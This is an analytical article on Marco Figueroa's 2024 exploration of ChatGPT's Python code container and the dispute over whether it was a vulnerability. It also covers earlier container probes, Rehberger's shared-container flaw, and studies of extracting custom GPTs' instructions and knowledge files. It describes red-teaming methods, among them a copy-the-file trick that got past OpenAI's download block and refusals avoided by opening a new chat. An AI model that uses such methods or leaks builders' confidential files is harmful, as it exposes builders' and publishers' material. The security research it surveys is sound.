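# 0DIN's exploration of ChatGPT's code container and the dispute over whether it found a vulnerability

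## ChatGPT's code container and what was known of it by mid-2024

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can run programs as well as write them. Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, so when a question calls for a calculation, a chart or a converted file, the model writes a short Python program, which runs in a Linux environment on a remote server. OpenAI built this environment, the code container, as a sandbox, so that programs inside it cannot read or affect anything outside.

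In November 2024 Marco Figueroa's *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* showed that ordinary users could list, upload, move and run files in the code container. They could also extract the instructions and files of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users tailor and share. Figueroa manages generative AI bug bounties at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and published the findings on the site of 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for such systems. OpenAI responded, in Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, that none of this was a vulnerability or even unexpected. Whether that response is sound depends on what the container is supposed to isolate, and from what, which outsiders had been investigating since the spring of 2023.

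### From prompt to result

OpenAI released the feature as an alpha called Code Interpreter in March 2023. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, 'Your Personal Data Analyst'* (2023) reported its beta release to subscribers that July. OpenAI later renamed it Advanced Data Analysis. The company promised a firewalled Python interpreter with temporary disk space and no internet access in its launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*. It worried mainly that code written by a model might have "unintended side-effects in the real world". OpenAI conceded that cutting off the internet made the feature less useful, but considered this the right initial tradeoff.

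Suppose a user attaches a file of sales figures and asks which products sold best. OpenAI's backend, the servers that run ChatGPT, starts a container for the user and copies the file into it. The model writes Python code that opens the file and adds up the sales. The backend sends this code to a small web server inside the container, which passes it to a Python kernel, a process that keeps Python running and keeps variables from one piece of code to the next. The kernel runs the code and sends the output, or an error message, back through the web server to the backend, where the model reads it and writes a reply to the user.

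In 2025, Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, reconstructed this path in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*. Park worked largely from the web server's source code, which ChatGPT would compress and offer for download on request. The part of the path inside the container is therefore well documented, but Park deduced the rest.

A container gives a program its own file system, user accounts and list of processes, so the program seems to have a computer to itself. ChatGPT's containers use Docker, the best-known container software, and Kubernetes manages them across many machines. The containers run Debian 12 (Bookworm), a free and very common version of Linux. The user's code runs under an account named "sandbox", without administrator rights. Files that the user uploads or the model creates go into the folder /mnt/data.

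### gVisor and the kernel from 2016

An ordinary container uses the kernel of the machine that hosts it, whereas a virtual machine simulates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. The kernel here is the core of an operating system, not the Python kernel. Programs use system calls to have it open a file, start a process or give them network access. Code that exploits a bug in the host's kernel may therefore be able to break out of the container.

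ChatGPT's container has an extra layer, gVisor, between the code and the host's kernel. gVisor is an open-source program from Google, and its developers describe it as an application kernel rather than a virtual machine or a filter on system calls. It intercepts the code's system calls and handles them itself, so the code rarely deals with the host's kernel directly. An attacker would have to get through gVisor first and then through the host.

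gVisor also has a habit that has misled a good many visitors. When a program asks which kernel it is running on, gVisor returns a fixed label: Linux 4.4.0, with a build date in January 2016. The container then looks like a neglected machine, years behind on its security updates, when the label tells nothing about the age of the software. OpenAI relies on the quirk. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that its bounty rules list the 2016 kernel among the signs that a researcher is still inside the sandbox (Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, thought the rules more informative than OpenAI's documentation).

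There is good evidence that ChatGPT uses gVisor, though one often-repeated piece of it is weaker than it looks. gVisor's list of users includes OpenAI, for "some higher-risk tasks" such as code execution, but the quoted words come from OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, which uses them about the company's research systems, not ChatGPT. A 2026 test by the blogger pncnmnp provides much better evidence. He had ChatGPT print the container's start-up log, and its first line reads "Starting gVisor...". For 2023 and 2024, the evidence is the 4.4.0 label, which a user had already copied out of the container in 2023.

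### Custom GPTs and bug bounties

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023. It is now retiring them in favour of plugins, and its help page *GPTs ChatGPT Enterprise version* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date. The builder of a custom GPT writes instructions, which the model receives before the conversation starts, and may upload knowledge files. The builder can keep the GPT private, share it, or publish it for anyone to use. When someone opens a stranger's GPT and it runs code, the model is therefore following the stranger's instructions inside the user's container.

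A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. The company publishes a scope, which lists the findings it will and will not pay for, and usually pays more for more serious flaws. For the code container, OpenAI's bug bounty programme seeks reports of sandbox escapes, which means running code or reading data outside the sandbox from within it. Running code inside the sandbox does not count. Mozilla's programme, 0DIN, also takes reports about other companies' models and passes them on to the company concerned.

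### Breaking the model's rules, 2023

*Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in July 2023, was the first detailed exploration of the container. It describes about 20 hours of experiments done in May of that year by someone who said they knew little about cybersecurity. The poster's method was to ask GPT-4, the model then behind the feature, which rules it had to follow in the container, and then to get it to break them.

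Most of the restrictions were easy to get around. GPT-4 said it could read and write only in designated folders, but it then read almost any file on the system and wrote and deleted files outside those folders. One folder with "internal" in its name held the code that handles requests from the backend. GPT-4 also said it could not run system commands, but it did run them. OpenAI had removed the network command "ping" from the machine, and although Python libraries offered a substitute, the poster never reached the internet with it. A single Python process could run for 120 seconds and write about 12 gigabytes. To write more, the poster had the model start several processes in a row, and two sessions crashed at around 90 gigabytes. Files also survived from one conversation to the next, contrary to what GPT-4 had told the poster.

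OpenAI had written in a README file for curious users of the container that "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system", which makes it hard to call this a break-in. The poster still considered the findings vulnerabilities and took them as evidence that OpenAI's security could not stop a moderately determined tester. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that anybody who rents a virtual machine in the cloud can do the same things with it. Another objected that the rules GPT-4 gave might be hallucinated, and the poster, who had never seen the actual instructions, expected that at least a third of the rules were. This undermines a good part of the post's argument, since breaking a rule that OpenAI never set is not a breach, but it doesn't affect the observations about files and processes.

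The most informative reply came from a commenter who said they had helped work on the feature, though it was not a statement by OpenAI. The commenter wrote that the intended boundaries are "not inside the Python interpreter, and they're not in the model". Nothing in the container was private, including the code that operates the service. According to the commenter, some of the limits that GPT-4 recited were there to keep it from making a mess of the machine, and others to stop users from accidentally crashing their own container. The block on internet access, however, was there to protect other people.

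Later events suggest the commenter was too relaxed about files carrying over between conversations. OpenAI provided one sandbox per user, so a user's sessions could overlap on disk. The commenter called this "a bit surprising" but said it had "no security impact". That view was defensible at the time, because whoever could read the files had put them there. Another reader was less sure, and suspected that systems outside the container might rely on sessions being separate.

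### Rehberger's shared container

Custom GPTs changed the position within months. Early in November 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that all the GPTs a person used, along with ordinary ChatGPT, worked in the same container. Rehberger's blog post on the finding, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*, gives a test that anyone could repeat:

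1. Upload a file in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.
2. Ask ChatGPT to list the files in /mnt/data, and see that the file is there.
3. Open a custom GPT made by a stranger, with code execution switched on.
4. Give it the same request. It lists the same file.

The container's hostname, the name a machine uses to identify itself, was also the same in both conversations. If a person uploaded a spreadsheet of their finances for ChatGPT to analyse and then used somebody else's GPT, that GPT had full access to the spreadsheet. The GPT's builder could write instructions that made the model read or overwrite anything in the folder.

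Builders were also exposed, because as soon as a GPT ran code, the system copied its knowledge files into the shared space, where the user's other GPTs could read them. Rehberger advised builders with private knowledge files to switch code execution off. Users had fewer options, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how long the container had to be idle before it reset itself, and a command that had once seemed to force a reset no longer worked.

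The block on internet access gave only limited protection against data theft. Code in the container could not send a stolen file anywhere, but the model could read the file and repeat its contents in the conversation. A GPT may also exchange data with outside services through connections called Actions, as Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* explains. Text from the container could in principle leave through an Action without the container opening a connection.

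Each user still had a separate container, so an attacker could not access a victim's directly. The attack worked only if the victim opened the malicious GPT before the container reset.

OpenAI confirmed that this was a security problem, then stopped answering Rehberger's questions about its status. He published after more than 90 days, the customary grace period. By then, the only visible change was that new GPTs had code execution off by default. Rehberger had asked for a separate container for every GPT session, and noted that Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, did not seem to share files between chats. OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024.

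No code escaped the sandbox, but one party could read another's files because OpenAI had put both in the same container. OpenAI accepted this as a vulnerability, though it would not have qualified under a rule that counts only escapes. Technically, it was the same behaviour that the LessWrong commenter had thought harmless a few months earlier.

### The container in June 2024

The repair seemed to be in place by June 2024, when a blogger published *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024) on the site Incoherency. The blogger wrote a file to /mnt/data in one chat and could not find it from a second chat that was open at the same time.

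The rest of the walkthrough gives the best public picture of the container from before Figueroa's post. The blogger got in by asking ChatGPT to run a command through Python. It sometimes refused on security grounds, apparently at random, but starting a new chat got past the refusal. (Willison found that OpenAI has since let the model use Bash, the standard Linux command line.) The machine had two processors and one gigabyte of memory, and ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Attempts to look up internet addresses and to connect to a known address both failed. The only visible connection came from the backend, outside the container, into the web server.

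The blogger copied out the web server's source code, around 650 lines with functions for uploading and downloading files and for starting and stopping Python kernels. Replacing that code looked possible, but restarting the web server shut down the whole container and erased the changes. Replacing it would have gained little anyway, since users could already run any code in the container. The only worthwhile attack the blogger saw was to have a modified web server send malformed replies to the program it communicated with outside the container, which might exploit a bug in that program.

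Nobody had demonstrated such an attack, but an error Park hit by accident in the same month suggests that the concern was reasonable. Park uploaded an Excel file containing a hyperlink, and ChatGPT responded with a generic error message. In Park's reconstruction, which is partly guesswork, the Python kernel failed to read the file, and the web server passed the error on in a form that the backend could not interpret. In December 2024 the same file produced a properly handled error, and Park concluded that OpenAI had patched the fault.

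The blogger found nothing they considered a vulnerability. They concluded in the walkthrough that users were simply able to use the sandboxed Linux environment they had been given.

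## What Figueroa did and found, May to November 2024

Figueroa came across the container by accident, a few weeks before the Incoherency walkthrough appeared. In May 2024 he asked ChatGPT to refactor some Python code (tidy it up without changing what it does) and got the error "directory not found". This puzzled him, because a program that only writes text has no directories to search. He wondered whether ChatGPT was running the code on one of OpenAI's machines, and mentioned the discovery on Twitter on 29 May. 0DIN published the full account on its site on 14 November.

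### "List files /" and "Hello, World!"

On Linux, the command "ls /" lists a machine's top-level folders. Figueroa expected ChatGPT to respond to it with a definition, and considered writing a Python script to run the command instead. Then he tried something closer to English, "list files /", and ChatGPT returned the list. The folders Dark Reading mentions, such as "bin", "dev" and "tmp", exist on practically every Linux machine.

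Figueroa calls this prompt injection. The term usually refers to an attack in which a model treats text from an untrusted party, such as a hidden line on a web page, as instructions. That did not happen here, since Figueroa was the user and the model did what he asked. Some writers use the term more loosely, for any prompt with an unexpected effect, and the post makes sense only if the term is read that way.

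Figueroa was most interested in the folder /home/sandbox/.openai_internal/ and decided to spend most of the next few hours there. He describes it as a "backstage pass" but does not explain what any of its files do. The LessWrong poster and the Incoherency blogger had both learned more from the service's internal code.

Figueroa then put his own program into the container. He dragged a Python file called "Marco hello_world.py" into the chat and asked ChatGPT to add it to /mnt/data and run it. ChatGPT ran it with exec(), a Python function that executes text as a program, and the script printed "Hello, World!" Next he had ChatGPT move the file to /home/sandbox/ and list that folder. The folder contained his script along with .bashrc and .profile, two settings files that Linux commonly puts in a user's home folder.

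None of this took special permissions, since the "sandbox" account would normally be able to write to its own home folder. Figueroa says very complex scripts worked just as well, but he doesn't include any. The news site BleepingComputer, whose article Wancore reposted, treated running custom scripts as the new part of the work, because other researchers had already disclosed much of the file access. But running scripts was also hardly new after the Incoherency walkthrough.

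Language models readily invent output, and a list of standard Linux folders is easy to invent, but there is evidence that ChatGPT did run code. It lets users see the code it writes and runs, as Embrace The Red notes, and earlier explorers had found much the same system. Figueroa suggested online that readers repeat the prompt from a different account and conclude that the answer is not a hallucination if half of it is the same. This is a poor test, because a model can make up the same standard list twice.

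### The file on a second account

Figueroa's post only briefly covers the claim with the most serious implications, that a user can share a prompt and the recipient can then access the file in its directory. He includes a screenshot that he says shows this working from a different account, and remarks on the "endless ways this could go wrong".

If the second account had really accessed the first account's container, this would be worse than the flaw Rehberger reported in 2023, which did not give one user access to another's container.

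There are less alarming explanations, though. ChatGPT may have copied the file into the recipient's own container when the recipient continued the shared conversation, or the model may have repeated text already in the conversation. Either way, the containers would still be separate, and the recipient would get something from a conversation the sender had chosen to share, though possibly more than the sender realised.

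Figueroa could have settled the matter with a few simple checks. He could have compared the hostnames of the two containers, as Rehberger did, or changed the file from one account and looked for the change from the other. He could also have used the second account to look for a file that was never mentioned in the shared conversation. He reports no such check, and he gives no steps for repeating the experiment, although he does for the "Hello, World!" script. At most, the post supports the claim that someone who receives a shared conversation can use a file from it. It is not good evidence that one user can enter another's session.

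### What stayed out of reach

BleepingComputer saw the report before publication and ran its own test. According to the reposted article, it uploaded a Python script that searched the sandbox for all text files. Some locations were inaccessible, including /root, the administrator's folder, and /etc/shadow, the file where Linux stores scrambled passwords. Nothing left the sandbox, and BleepingComputer concluded that the environment appeared properly isolated.

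This is decent evidence that the ordinary Linux permissions worked, but weak evidence about how hard it would have been to escape the container, because Figueroa did not try. Searching for text files and running a script that prints a greeting do not test the container's isolation. He told BleepingComputer that for legal reasons he could not upload "malicious" scripts to attempt an escape.

Apart from the ambiguous screenshot, he showed no evidence of access to another user's session. He also did not obtain any model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. There is no reason to expect them in the container, because the model runs elsewhere. Dark Reading blurred this distinction when it wrote that users could access the "inner workings" of the language model. They could access only the machine that runs Python code for the model.

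Figueroa has suggested that he knew more than he published. He told readers online that the post went as far as "legal" would let him, that people could do a lot in the container that he wished he could write about, and that part two was cancelled. 0DIN's publication policy may also have constrained him. Figueroa explains that 0DIN publishes a vulnerability only with the written consent of the model's developer, so if 0DIN followed that policy here, OpenAI had agreed to publication. The unpublished material may have been more serious, but outsiders cannot assess it and so cannot use it to judge what he found.

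### Instructions and knowledge files

The rest of the post deals with custom GPTs, where the findings matter more because the material belongs to other people. Figueroa uses 0DIN's own GPT as an example to describe how a user can get a GPT to reveal its instructions and provide its "knowledge" as a download. Instructions and knowledge leak in different ways, and a builder needs different defences for each, although Figueroa treats them as much the same.

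Instructions are part of the model's context, which is all the input it uses to write a reply. A model can repeat what is in its context, so a user who asks in the right way may get the instructions back. This doesn't involve the code container, and switching off code execution doesn't prevent it. According to Figueroa, 0DIN's instructions might cover how to identify vulnerabilities, disclose them responsibly and allocate rewards. The model may leave things out or invent them, so the user cannot be sure that the text is accurate. 0DIN could have compared the output with the original, but Figueroa does not mention doing so.

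Knowledge files, by contrast, are ordinary files once the system has copied them into the container. A user can ask for a list of them, have the model zip them, and download the archive. The user then has the builder's actual documents rather than the model's account of them.

The procedure is easy to follow. nynnelucca asked *Can a customGPT access the knowledge base of another customGPT* on OpenAI's user forum, and another user tried it with a GPT called SalesforceAIO. That user asked for the names of its files, then a summary of one, and finally a zipped copy with a download link, which worked. Like Rehberger, the user advised turning off code execution to keep files private.

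Figueroa also had 0DIN's GPT zip its knowledge for download. He defines "knowledge data" as the configuration that determines how a GPT is taught to think, and in the same passage calls the same material "instructions". Dark Reading went further, placing knowledge data "even deeper down" than the instructions, as a foundational structure that defines how the model thinks. That is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, knowledge is reference material such as guides and handbooks, and rules for the GPT's behaviour belong in the instructions. Someone who downloads a GPT's knowledge files gets the builder's documents, which may well be confidential but do not describe how the model reasons.

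The problem was also a year old. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) first covered it on 10 November 2023. By 14 November, OpenAI was showing builders a warning when they uploaded a file that users could download it if code execution was on.

### How many GPTs gave up their files

Figueroa's example is a single GPT that belonged to his own organisation. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the problem across the GPT Store, OpenAI's public directory of custom GPTs. They used metadata, such as names and descriptions, that a program had gathered on 651,022 GPTs in July 2024 by searching the store for the 10,000 most common English words. About 24% of these GPTs (154,870) had knowledge files, with an average of four files each.

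Talking to all of them would have taken four to six years, because OpenAI limits how many prompts an account can send. The researchers therefore chose the 1,000 most used GPTs and 500 random ones, of which 1,466 proved accessible, and recorded both the visible replies and the messages that pass between the browser and OpenAI's servers. They found five routes by which information about the files gets out:

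| Route | What a user can obtain | Needs code execution? |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata from the store's search | The ID, type and number of files | No |
| Hidden message that sets up a conversation | IDs, titles, types and sizes | No |
| Results of the tool that searches the files | IDs, titles and full text, for some of the files | No |
| Code container | The original files | Yes |
| The model's replies | Varying details, some of them invented | No |

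In the first three routes, OpenAI's servers send the data to the user's browser. The browser doesn't display it, but anyone who monitors the traffic can read it without having to persuade the model to reveal anything. Of these routes, the search tool reveals the most, and it exposed the text of 55.3% of the files in the tested GPTs. It seems to take the smallest files first and leave out the rest once the total passes about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

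The model's replies were the least reliable route. Earlier researchers had often counted an attack as successful if the model named a file, without knowing whether the file existed. Shen and colleagues could check the names against the hidden messages. Accuracy was 84% for GPTs with code execution and 65% for those without, because some GPTs listed only a few of their files and others made files up. The researchers left leaked instructions out of the study because they had nothing comparable to check them against. The instructions in Figueroa's post have the same problem.

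The clearest result came from the code container, where OpenAI had restricted downloads of the original files. If a user asked a GPT for a download link to one, the link worked for the GPT's builder, but anyone else got the error "File not found". The researchers got past this by asking the GPT to copy the file to a new file and link to the copy. The restriction apparently applied to the original file and not to its contents, so users could download the copy. This may also be why zipping works, since a zip archive is a new file too.

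They tried the copying trick on 450 GPTs with knowledge files:

| Code execution | GPTs tested | GPTs that gave up files | Files downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 (95.95%) | 1,177 of 1,266 |
| Off | 154 | 0 | 0 of 587 |

Of the 12 GPTs that resisted, six were faulty and could not produce download links for any file. The other six had instructions from their builders not to reveal the files. In the whole collection, 83,208 GPTs had both knowledge files and code execution, so Shen and colleagues estimate that nearly 80,000 GPTs were at risk, with 388,656 files between them. The sample may not be quite representative, because code execution was on in 66% of it, compared with 54% of all the GPTs with knowledge files. But the success rate was almost 96%, so the true figure would have to be very different to change the overall conclusion.

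The researchers call this privilege escalation, the standard term for gaining rights an account is not supposed to have. Their finding complicates OpenAI's warning to builders that users could download the files, because OpenAI had also built a mechanism to stop users from doing so.

Some of the files were clearly not meant for the public, such as internal training materials for certification exams priced at over $2,000. The builders had no right to share some of the others. Two of the researchers reviewed 566 of the leaked PDFs and classed 163 of them (28.8%) as infringing copyright because they carried an explicit notice against copying. These included digital copies of books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly. For these files, the leak harmed the publishers more than the builders.

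Builders could protect their files, though not very well. Shen and colleagues took three protective instructions from GPTs that had resisted and combined each with three ordinary sets of instructions, using four test documents. One worked when it was the GPT's only instruction but failed completely when combined with any of the ordinary sets. The best one, which explicitly forbade downloading and copying, protected everything except a quarter of the files in one combination. Switching off code execution was more dependable, but the search tool could still expose the text. To prevent this, the researchers suggest uploading about 100,000 tokens of random text as a decoy, to use up the tool's limit before it reaches the real files. Because the tool starts with the smallest files, the decoys would presumably have to be smaller than the files they protect.

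### Changes since then

OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report, but there is no clear sign that it has since changed how it protects the files. The latest entry in OpenAI's *GPT Release Notes* is from May 2024, before any of this work appeared, although OpenAI says the list may be incomplete. Its current guide for builders, *Creating and editing GPTs*, describes no new safeguard against downloads.

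A 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT code interpreter doesn't work on non-creator accounts*, could point to a change. In it, a user describes a GPT that ran code for its builder and for a second account. Once the user added a knowledge file, whether a PDF or plain text, code execution failed for everyone but the builder. If OpenAI did this on purpose, it would close the copying route entirely, but builders would lose a feature they rely on. It may instead be a bug, as the user believed, and the user had received no explanation from OpenAI.

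OpenAI is already retiring custom GPTs. According to its *GPTs in ChatGPT*, personal accounts can no longer create them, and most workspaces on Enterprise, the version for large organisations, lost the option on 26 October 2026. Existing GPTs remain usable until their retirement date. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and those with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027, two months longer than the rest. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* adds that a public GPT follows the timetable of the workspace where its builder created it, even for people who use it from a personal account.

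Some builders will be able to move their instructions and knowledge into a plugin. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* covers how to share plugins and control access to them, but not whether people who install a plugin can download the files that came from the old GPT.

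## The dispute over feature or flaw

Once Figueroa thought he had enough for a bug report, he went to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bug bounty. The page showed a potential payout of $20,000, but he found in the rules that OpenAI had put his discovery out of scope.

### OpenAI's rule

Willison quoted the rule on 14 November 2024, the day Figueroa's post appeared. OpenAI excludes running code in the sandboxed Python interpreter because it is "an intended product feature". Anyone who thinks they have run code outside the sandbox must include the output of "uname -a", a Linux command that prints the kernel's version and build date. OpenAI provides the output from inside the sandbox for comparison, which shows a kernel from 2016. It also lists two other signs that code is still inside the sandbox. The command "whoami", which prints the name of the current account, returns "sandbox", and "ps",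 which lists running processes, shows none belonging to other users.

This is a sensible filter for reports of escapes, because someone who has just listed the container's folders can run the commands and see that they are still inside. But the filter detects only escapes, so it would have missed the shared-container flaw that Rehberger described on Embrace The Red, which OpenAI accepted as a security problem.

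The rule also applies only to code, whereas a custom GPT's instructions leak through the model's replies. An older rule probably covers those leaks. When OpenAI opened the programme in 2023, it excluded "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" unless they had a further security impact it could verify, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. OpenAI excluded safety problems on the grounds that they are not separate bugs it can fix directly.

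Figueroa writes that OpenAI lets users extract instructions and knowledge for the sake of transparency, and that the instructions are "meant to be accessible". Neither rule supports this explanation. The documentation that OpenAI cited to Dark Reading includes this advice to builders: "Don't include information you do not want the user to know". This is a warning that instructions may not stay secret, which doesn't mean that OpenAI wants people to read them.

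His explanation works even less well for knowledge files. Shen and colleagues later found that OpenAI had blocked anyone but the builder from downloading these files directly. Figueroa lists "Downloading Knowledge Data" as out of scope, but he describes it as saving responses the GPT has generated, not as downloading the builder's documents.

### What OpenAI told the press

BleepingComputer asked OpenAI for comment two days before the post came out, and a spokesperson said the company was looking into the issues. In an email to Dark Reading, an OpenAI representative denied that there was any vulnerability and claimed that the research contained "technical inaccuracies". Dark Reading asked for specifics, but its article doesn't include any. OpenAI may have meant errors such as Figueroa's confusion of knowledge files with instructions, but an unspecified charge of inaccuracy is weak evidence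 against the research.

The representative also pointed to the warning about downloads that builders see when they upload files. OpenAI had added it without saying whether the downloads were a bug or a feature. The Decoder had emailed to ask but had received no answer by the time the warning appeared. OpenAI's current guide for builders, *Creating and editing GPTs*, contains neither of the warnings quoted to Dark Reading, though the upload page may still show the one about downloads.

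It is less clear what Figueroa reported to OpenAI. His post describes going to Bugcrowd and reading the rules but does not mention whether he submitted anything. According to BleepingComputer's *ChatGPT allows access to underlying sandbox OS playbook data*, he reported five flaws, and OpenAI showed interest in only one and shared no plans to restrict access further. Waqas went further in the news site Hackread's *Mozilla 0Din Warns of ChatGPT Sandbox Flaws Enabling Python Execution*, writing that OpenAI had "addressed" one of the five.

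Waqas credits Figueroa's write-up, but the post doesn't mention five flaws or a fix. Hackread most likely followed BleepingComputer and misreported OpenAI's interest in one flaw as a fix. The post and BleepingComputer's account can both be true, because Figueroa may have contacted OpenAI outside Bugcrowd. Neither BleepingComputer nor Hackread lists the five flaws or identifies the one that interested OpenAI, so there is no way to check whether OpenAI ever fixed it.

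OpenAI's bounty rules have not made such disputes easier to resolve. At launch, they forbade researchers from publishing the vulnerabilities they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, called this "shortsighted" in an interview with TechTarget. She argued that the public should know about problems a company chooses not to fix.

BleepingComputer found no direct safety or privacy concern in what Figueroa did in the container, but doubted that OpenAI had intended to allow so much, because users who move files could corrupt the sandbox. This argument is weak, since users who break their own container mostly inconvenience themselves.

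### Figueroa's two positions

Figueroa's post ends by agreeing with OpenAI. "The sandbox is not a security flaw", he writes, and he says the real challenge for researchers is to escape it. But he told Dark Reading, "I think this is a pure design flaw." He expected someone would eventually find a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about.

The two statements are compatible if a design can be bad before anyone knows how to exploit it. Figueroa argued that hackers find bugs by following up errors, as he had done with "directory not found", and that the information ChatGPT reveals could help them break out of the sandbox. He added that if trial and error failed, they could ask the language model for help. He also complained that the access he had found was undocumented.

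He had a point about the documentation, since Willison learned more from the bounty rules than from OpenAI's official pages. His argument about zero-days is only partly right. Details of the internal code help an attacker, and the Incoherency blogger found a possible target by reading the web server's source. OpenAI could have made that code harder to read, perhaps by running the web server under a separate account.

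But this would not have removed an attacker's main opportunity, which is to run code. Anyone who can run Python in the container can send system calls to gVisor, whose source code is public, and look for mistakes in how it handles them. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop users from running code of their choosing, and the feature would lose most of its value.

### What other programmers thought

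Programmers who discussed the post online were mostly unimpressed. One compared it to claiming a break-in at Replit, a website for writing and running code, after listing the contents of a folder there. Another said it was like reporting that AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' code, lets people run code. In their view, running a command is not a breach if the service is meant to run commands.

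One reader also saw no prompt injection in the post, and Figueroa's earlier definition supports that view. His August 2024 introduction to the bounty programme, Mozilla's *0Din*, defines prompt injection as malicious input meant "to subvert the AI's intended operations".

The comparison with Lambda fails for custom GPTs, however, because their users can access documents that belong to the builder, while Lambda's customers run their own code on their own files. One commenter called this the only real exception in a post that otherwise contained little resembling a vulnerability. The commenter was almost certainly Willison, since the comment mentions "my own JavaScript Code Interpreter", a GPT that includes a copy of Deno, a program for running JavaScript. *Exploring GPTs* (Willison, 2023) describes building that GPT.

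Willison knew of earlier complaints about the downloads and was a little surprised that OpenAI had not dealt with them. He also explained that OpenAI could not simply keep all knowledge files out of the container, because his own GPT needs Deno there so that the Python code can run it. But a handbook that a builder uploads only for the model to search doesn't need to be there. He therefore suggested letting builders choose whether each file is available to the search tool, the code container or both.

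This was a good suggestion. It would have blocked the copying trick that Shen and colleagues later used, at least for files that builders reserved for search, but the search tool could still have exposed the text of those files.

### What 0DIN pays for

Mozilla launched 0DIN in June 2024 with rewards of up to $15,000. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak* lists prompt injection, denial of service (making a system unavailable) and training data poisoning among the problems 0DIN covered. Figueroa's August 2024 introduction also mentions leaks of training data and guardrail jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules. Neither mentions code containers, but both give only examples, so 0DIN may already have had a category for them.

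0DIN's *Program Scope* now includes a $2,500 reward for an "interpreter jailbreak", which it defines as using a model's ability to run code or invoke tools "to escape its sandbox". This is essentially OpenAI's criterion, and Figueroa's exploration would not meet it. 0DIN's top reward is still $15,000, but it is now for extracting a model's weights or details of its architecture.

The same page lists $100 for "prompt extraction", which means getting a model to reveal its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation). But it marks the category "N/A" for every model listed, including all 12 from OpenAI. 0DIN doesn't explain the label. Presumably it no longer pays for these reports.

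The programme's terms, which 0DIN updated on 2 October 2026, are looser. They still rate prompt extraction as a low-severity bug, and they define an interpreter jailbreak as bypassing "execution environment restrictions" to run arbitrary code. A researcher might do that without leaving the sandbox, for example by running a command that the environment is supposed to block. The terms refer readers to the scope page for more up-to-date information, so that page's narrower definition probably applies.

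The terms also cover bugs in applications built around models. These must start with a prompt injection and lead to an unauthorised action:

- A read violation takes data out through the application (low to medium severity).
- A write violation changes data (medium to high).
- An execute violation runs commands or code (high to severe).

Under these categories, whether a report describes a violation depends heavily on what the user was authorised to do. Running Python in ChatGPT's container is not an execute violation, because OpenAI authorises it.

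0DIN has also changed its stated policy on publication. Figueroa wrote in 2024 that 0DIN needed the developer's written consent to publish. Under the current terms, 0DIN decides for itself when a flaw in a model is harmless enough to publish. If the flaw is in an application and the company responds, 0DIN gives it up to 120 days to fix the problem.

### Boundary, secret or expectation

People in this dispute apply at least three criteria for a vulnerability, usually without stating them. One, used in OpenAI's bounty rule, is whether someone has crossed a boundary. This is the easiest criterion to test, and engineers can repair a failed boundary. But the result depends on which boundaries count. The rule about code execution includes only the boundary around the sandbox, but OpenAI also separates users from each other, and by the time of Figueroa's post it had separated conversations too.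 It also tried to keep knowledge files private to their builder.

Outsiders cannot always prove that a boundary has failed. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes an ordinary ChatGPT conversation that produced what looked like a stranger's medical records. Reviewers first closed the report as not reproducible. After an internal review found a real fault that occurred "only in narrow conditions", they reopened the report, gave it the top priority rating and awarded $2,000. OpenAI says it has fixed the fault.

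Uzonyi considers this a confirmed leak, but OpenAI did not confirm that the records were genuine or belonged to another user. A model can generate convincing fake records, so the only way to settle the question is to check these records against OpenAI's data. Uzonyi recommends that companies do this before dismissing such a report.

Another criterion is whether someone has exposed a secret. A list of standard Debian folders isn't a secret, but a GPT's instructions and files may be. Under this criterion, though, builders could create a vulnerability just by declaring something confidential. In *GPT Sharing Knowledge Base Despite Instructions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a builder was puzzled that a GPT sometimes revealed the titles and filenames of its documents after being told they were "strictly confidential". The builder had a fair reason to want secrecy, but had relied on an instruction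 to the model to protect it.

The remaining criterion is whether the product has broken a reasonable expectation. Figueroa told Dark Reading that people had put their organisations' data into GPTs "thinking it's not available to everyone". That expectation is less reasonable for anyone who has read OpenAI's warning. In another forum thread, *GPTs uploaded data*, one user advised builders of public GPTs to upload only what they were comfortable making public.

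But the warning does not settle the matter. It was missing when OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, and the publishers whose books some builders uploaded had no reason to see it. OpenAI's block on direct downloads could also mislead a careful builder, who might test their GPT from a second account, ask for a file, get "File not found", and conclude that the file was safe.

The table applies the three criteria to Figueroa's findings. Its last column uses 0DIN's current categories, because his post gives only OpenAI's classification.

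| Finding | Boundary crossed? | Secret exposed? | Reasonable expectation broken? | OpenAI | 0DIN's current rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the container's files | No | No | No | Intended feature | Not an interpreter jailbreak |
| Uploading, running and moving files | No | No | No | Intended feature | Not an interpreter jailbreak |
| Opening a file from a shared conversation on a second account | Not shown | Possibly | Possibly, if the sender didn't realise that the file was included | No specific answer | Unclear; a read violation would need a prompt injection and unauthorised access |
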